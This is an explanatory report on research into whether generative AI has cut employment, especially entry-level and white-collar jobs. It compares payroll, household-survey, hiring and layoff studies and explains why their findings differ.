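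Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in 2026 compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job. Including these graduates raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

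Unemployment had already been rising before then. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that over three years it rose among both young graduates and young people without degrees. Graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so if AI were the main cause, their unemployment should have risen more. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, did find a small shift in household survey data. The share of employment made up by young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025.

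Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' pay. This is weak evidence about beginners, because graduates a company didn't hire have no earnings there to measure.

### Why the results differ

The researchers counted different things and compared them with different groups:

| Study | Who | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | Same ages in less exposed occupations, since November 2022 | 19% lower employment |
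| Tucker | Ages 22–24 in exposed industries | The period before ChatGPT, with less exposed industries stable | 12% lower employment |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Juniors at firms that adopted AI | Juniors at other firms, since early 2023 | 9% lower employment |
| Raymond and Dillon | Junior software engineers at firms that adopted Copilot | Firms with later contract reviews | 40% fewer hires |
| Anthropic | Ages 22–25 starting exposed jobs | The rate in 2022 | 14% fewer job starts |
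| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Earlier summers, older graduates, young people without degrees | No significant rise in unemployment |

Some of these results are compatible, because unemployment can stay flat while professional careers become harder to enter. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst works in a shop instead, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The same is true if the graduate stays at university, since Fairlie and Wu count only people who have left education.

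A fall in hiring also takes time to reduce employment. If a company has four junior analysts and normally hires two a year, a 40 per cent cut means 1.2 hires instead of two. After a year it has 3.2 juniors on average, 20 per cent fewer than before. Raymond and Dillon's 40 per cent fall in hiring is therefore compatible with the smaller falls in employment, even before allowing for coding being unusually exposed.

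Findings also differ because of the comparison group. Occupations exposed to AI suffered more from the end of the pandemic boom, so comparing them with less exposed occupations can overstate the harm from AI. Raymond and Dillon could check this because some of their firms never bought Copilot. Even at those firms, the monthly rate of technical hiring fell from 2.7 per cent of staff to 1.8 per cent between January 2022 and December 2024. They conclude that wider forces explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

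Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms can understate the harm to employment. Firms that bought Copilot early were already hiring more people each month before it launched. If they kept growing faster for the same reasons, a simple comparison would hide some or all of the harm. This may help explain why some researchers find that employment holds up or grows where companies use AI.

The start date matters because exposed occupations were near a peak in early 2022 and were already declining before ChatGPT. Someone who measures only from November 2022 misses that earlier decline and attributes everything afterwards to the AI era. Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem because each firm had its own review date. Their design gives good reason to believe that AI reduced junior hiring in programming, but it cannot show how much of the wider decline among young workers AI caused. The engineers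 these firms did not hire may have found work at smaller ones.

### From coding to office assistants

This evidence is not a clean test of an assistant that handles email and scheduling, because AI can do much of the main work in the most exposed jobs. By Anthropic's measure, computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75 per cent of their tasks covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks are also near the top, at 67 per cent. The company's analysts, by contrast, spend an eighth of their week on email and scheduling.

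Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar gap in the payroll data after leaving out computer occupations and technology firms, so programmers alone don't explain it. In a reply to critics published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), they attributed the steep fall in employment of young software developers to several factors, not only AI.

Comparisons between occupations could also miss the effect of an email assistant, because almost every office job involves email. If the assistant saved time for both junior programmers and junior human resources officers, and employers hired slightly fewer of each, comparing the two occupations would hide most of the effect.

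The coding results are more useful for judging which junior jobs an assistant could threaten. In the period Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions while a person directed it, so it was an assistant rather than an agent. It still reduced junior hiring, because those firms hired beginners mostly to write code. By that standard, a tool that answers email poses little threat to a junior analyst, but a tool that only reads and summarises documents poses more of a threat to a junior lawyer who spends most of the week doing that.

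## What economy-wide job data can and cannot show

If AI leads a firm to hire fewer junior analysts, but the people it would have hired all find similar jobs elsewhere, AI has changed where analysts work but not how many there are. A study of individual firms can't show whether this happens, but economy-wide data can because they include workers wherever they end up.

Most studies of economy-wide job data find that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has changed little for workers of all ages combined. But the studies have wide margins of error, and AI still saves only a small share of working time, so employers could have cut one job for every 40 hours a week that AI saves without the studies detecting it.

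### Studies that find no clear effect

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, looked for displaced workers in the Current Population Survey of American households. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.94 points in the least exposed. People who lose their jobs may retire or change careers instead of looking for the same work, so the researchers also checked whether exposed workers had become more likely to leave the labour force or move into less exposed occupations. They found no sign of either.

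Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five measures of exposure to AI. On two of them, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. The difference was 0.2 percentage points with GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and her colleagues, and 0.3 percentage points with another set of ratings produced by a language model. Eckhardt and Goldschlag do not attribute these differences to AI, because exposed workers also differ from others in education and pay.

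Differences of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) makes a similar comparison for November 2022 to January 2026. Unemployment rose 0.21 points more among the most exposed workers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.15 points less to 0.58 points more.

Exposed workers might also keep their jobs while their colleagues lose theirs to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the others' work and cuts one of the less exposed jobs. To look for this effect, they compared industries and found that those with the most exposed workers had grown steadily since the pandemic. This is a weak check, since an industry can grow for many reasons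 even if AI slows its growth a little.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford also found little change in the same household survey. He concludes in *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) that AI's effect on total employment is probably small so far. Chandar also co-wrote the payroll study that found a 19 per cent gap among young workers, and the two results are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations, and their employment falls by 19 per cent while nobody else's changes, total employment in those occupations falls by only 1.9 per cent. The household survey is also poorly suited to measuring young workers' employment, because it includes few people of any one age in any one occupation.

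The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has studied the question several times. It first tracked the share of workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the occupations at greatest risk should have shrunk. The researchers instead found a broadly stable labour market.

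In May 2026 the lab compared more and less exposed occupations using synthetic difference-in-differences. This method gives more weight to the less exposed occupations whose past employment best matches that of the more exposed ones, so that the two groups start from a similar trend. For early 2026, Meng and Chen put the margin of error for the average occupation's share of employment at about 0.008 percentage points either way. For an occupation that employs 0.2 per cent of all workers, that equals a rise or fall of 4 per cent in its share. EconoTimes reports that the lab's next analysis, in October 2026, again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

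To see how much displacement these results leave room for, Meng and Chen redid the lab's comparison and Chandar's with data from the household survey. For Chandar's they compared the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, which is simpler than Chandar's own index of the occupational mix. They also ran a third comparison, using official figures for 686 occupations:

| Comparison | Period | Employment growth in more exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones | 95% confidence interval |
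|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, redone | early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −4.9% to +7.9% |
| Chandar, redone | late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.8% to +6.5% |
| 686 occupations, per standard deviation of exposure | May 2022 to May 2025 | −0.7% | −2.2% to +0.8% |

The third comparison allows for wages and sets each occupation against others in the same broad group, such as other office jobs. When Meng and Chen compared occupations across all groups, employment fell by a statistically significant 2.7 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019, before chatbots, gave a fall of 1.6 per cent. Although that earlier fall was not quite significant, it suggests that exposed occupations may already have been growing more slowly.

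Employment could also hold steady because pay falls instead. If the company wanted less analysis, it might keep all 20 analysts but give them no raise for several years. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that moving from an occupation with low exposure (the 10th percentile) to one with high exposure (the 90th) was associated with a 4.9 per cent fall in wages and no detectable change in employment. In a second dataset, starting wages fell by almost 11 per cent.

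By contrast, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) report that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, with little change in unemployment (*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*). Because studies disagree on whether pay rose or fell, pay data don't yet show whether demand for exposed workers has fallen.

### How much displacement the data could hide

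In the surveys that Meng and Chen use, American workers aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours, or about 34 to 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. These averages are lower than the two hours a week that each of the 20 analysts saves because they include people who never use AI.

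If a team of 20 analysts saved only the national average amount of time, and their employer cut an hour of paid work for every hour saved, the team would lose 0.3 to 0.4 of a job. At the same rate, a group of 1,000 analysts would lose 14 to 22 jobs. The team's manager would not notice a change that small, and it would be hard to find in a national survey too.

Meng and Chen tested whether the studies could have found it. They needed a way to compare a fall in employment with the time people spend using AI, so they defined the employment response, q:

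change in the logarithm of employment = −q × share of working time spent with AI

For small changes, q is roughly the percentage by which employment falls for each 1 per cent of working time that people spend using AI. The test then has four steps:

1. Work out what q would be under full conversion. For the dates in the Budget Lab comparison, workers reported saving 0.36 hours for each hour they used AI, or about 22 minutes. Full conversion therefore means a q of 0.36.
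2. Estimate how much AI each occupation uses. Meng and Chen assume that an occupation with twice the exposure score, by Anthropic's measure, spends twice as large a share of its time using AI.
3. Take the worst result for exposed occupations that the confidence interval allows. In the Budget Lab comparison, that is a relative fall of 4.9 per cent.
4. Calculate the q that would produce this fall, and compare it with full conversion.

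Neither the Budget Lab comparison nor Chandar's excludes full conversion, because in both it falls below the largest q that fits the data. That limit is 0.39 for the Budget Lab comparison, with full conversion at 0.36, and 0.45 for Chandar's, with full conversion at 0.35.

If analysts across the country spend 10 per cent of their time using AI, full conversion would reduce their employment by roughly 3.6 per cent. The Budget Lab comparison is consistent with a fall of up to roughly 3.9 per cent, so it cannot distinguish full conversion from no displacement.

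The Budget Lab result comes close to excluding full conversion. Meng and Chen estimate the confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of occupations from the data. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 499 draws, one variant of the comparison appeared to exclude full conversion. With almost two million draws, the limit was 0.38 and the variant no longer excluded it. Under their assumptions, a somewhat more precise survey might therefore settle the question. For the comparison of 686 occupations to do so, the margin of error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 per cent.

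None of this is evidence that displacement occurred. In both household-survey comparisons, the best estimate is that employment grew slightly faster in exposed occupations, and the confidence intervals include substantial gains as well as losses. If employers had cut two hours of work for every hour saved, q would be about 0.7, well above either limit. On Meng and Chen's assumptions, the results therefore rule out losses that large across exposed occupations as a whole.

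The second step, which assumes that AI use is proportional to exposure, is the most doubtful. Anthropic's measure gives 379 occupations a score of zero, but people in them presumably still write email. Across 22 broad occupation groups, Meng and Chen found that time spent using AI rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they had assumed, although this estimate is imprecise. If this held for individual occupations, AI use would differ much less between the more and less exposed groups, and the Budget Lab comparison would be consistent with a q of about 1.7, almost five times full conversion. Use of an email assistant probably varies even less between occupations.

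Meng and Chen also assume that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, that exposed and less exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, and that AI does not cause workers to move between the two groups. If ten analysts lost their jobs to AI and became teachers, the exposed group would shrink by ten and the less exposed group would grow by ten, so comparing the groups would overstate the loss. Meng and Chen acknowledge in the paper that they made several choices about which occupations to include after seeing the results.

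The same surveys would be more informative if people used AI more. If people used AI for 20 per cent of their working time and still saved 0.36 hours for each hour of use, turning all the saved time into job cuts would eliminate about 7 per cent of jobs, which is easier to detect than 2 per cent. Meng and Chen recommend that researchers who track employment also publish how many hours each occupation spends using AI, so that nobody has to infer those hours from exposure scores.

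### The missing white-collar jobs

Another approach is to compare white-collar employment with its earlier growth. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

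The report attributes the gap to slower hiring, not layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the wider economy. This fits the evidence that firms have cut junior hiring most.

The fall of 700,000 is a count of jobs, but the 1.5 million depends on a line drawn through earlier years and extended for about seven more. A small change in the slope of that line makes a large difference by 2026:

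| What white-collar employment is compared with | Jobs expected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–19 trend | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| The same trend, with growth 0.25 percentage points a year slower | 32.8 million | 0.9 million |
| The same trend, with growth 0.5 percentage points a year slower | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| Level in April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |

One could argue for a slower trend, because the American population and labour force are now growing more slowly. One could also argue for a faster trend, because the years from 2005 to 2019 include the financial crisis. A line drawn only through the recovery that followed would probably be steeper and give a larger gap. Starting in April 2023 also affects the comparison, because employers had just been through a hiring boom.

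According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of that boom may account for some of the missing jobs. Over-hiring explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the gap with the earlier trend. A company that needed 20 analysts, hired 23 during the boom and then let three go is back to 20. In the same way, reversing the boom would return employment to its earlier trend. Employment is now 1.5 million below that trend, so something else must explain the gap, unless the trend line itself is too steep.

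Interest rates could explain a fall below the path. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies postpone projects and need fewer analysts, engineers and managers to plan them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive and, like Iscenko and Curto Millet, finds that interest rates fit the timing of the fall in job postings better than AI does. Ordinary downturns can also produce patterns that look like the effect of AI. Meng and Chen report that young workers in the occupations now exposed to AI had similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

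The size of the gap doesn't show whether AI caused it. If AI saved white-collar workers the national average of 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their time and employers cut every saved hour, that would eliminate about 450,000 to 700,000 jobs. Office workers probably save more time than the average worker, so cutting all their saved hours could account for most of the 1.5 million. But that calculation assumes, rather than shows, that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. The decline also began in 2023, when fewer people used AI at work.

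The latest monthly figures are weak, but they don't help identify the cause. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) reports that American employers outside farming cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 92,000. The government also lowered its figures for the previous two months by a total of 135,000. In 2025, monthly estimates changed by an average of 53,000 between the first and third releases, so November's small loss could become a gain. A single month's total combines all nonfarm jobs, from nursing to construction, so it can't show how AI affected analysts.

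November's unemployment rate illustrates why a steady rate is poor evidence against displacement. The rate fell by 0.11 percentage points to 4.03 per cent, although only 22,000 more people had work. It fell mainly because the labour force, which leaves out jobless people who have stopped looking for work, shrank by 178,000.

### Layoffs that employers and workers attribute to AI

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that AI had become the most common reason in Challenger's monthly survey by May 2026, and puts total cuts attributed to AI at 113,000 by mid-May.

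These announcements are weak evidence because they can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. A company that hired too many people may attribute layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. Another may replace people with AI and call it restructuring to avoid criticism. Announcements also describe plans, and the company may later hire people for other work. The count leaves out jobs that companies cut by not replacing people who leave.

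Surveys of companies find that some have cut jobs because of AI, but fewer than expected to. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 had expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later. About two thirds reported little or no change because of AI. Still, 39 per cent expected a reduction over the following year. That forecast deserves some scepticism because the previous one was more than twice the reported figure, although the AI available to companies has improved since then.

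S&P Global (2026) found that the share of large companies reporting job losses from AI was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting job gains. But 83 per cent of the 1,200 companies in its global share index employed fewer people in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than AI could plausibly explain. When most large companies are shrinking at once, it is hard to know which would have kept their staff without AI.

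Laid-off workers give very different answers about AI's role depending on the question. Gallup asked them to describe the main cause of their layoff in their own words, and in early 2026 only 1 per cent named AI. Resume Genius, a company that sells help with job applications, asked 1,000 laid-off workers whether AI or automation had played a role. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026), 53 per cent believed it had, including 22 per cent who said their employer had confirmed it. A layoff can have several causes, so many more people will agree that AI contributed than will name it as the main reason.

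The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026. The survey covered workers in general, not only people who had been laid off. About 3 per cent, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job because of AI. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 per cent, and a handful of people misreading the question could noticeably change the result.

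Three per cent of the American workforce would be nearly five million people, many times the number of layoffs that employers have attributed to AI. Some of those workers may have lost freelance work or one of several jobs, which no company would announce. Others may have blamed AI for the loss of a job they would have lost anyway, since workers seldom know all the reasons for their employer's decision. Many may also have found other work, in which case total employment would have fallen by far less than five million.

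Fear of AI could influence such answers. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing a job to generative AI within two years. Yet they found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations, relative to others, as AI spread.
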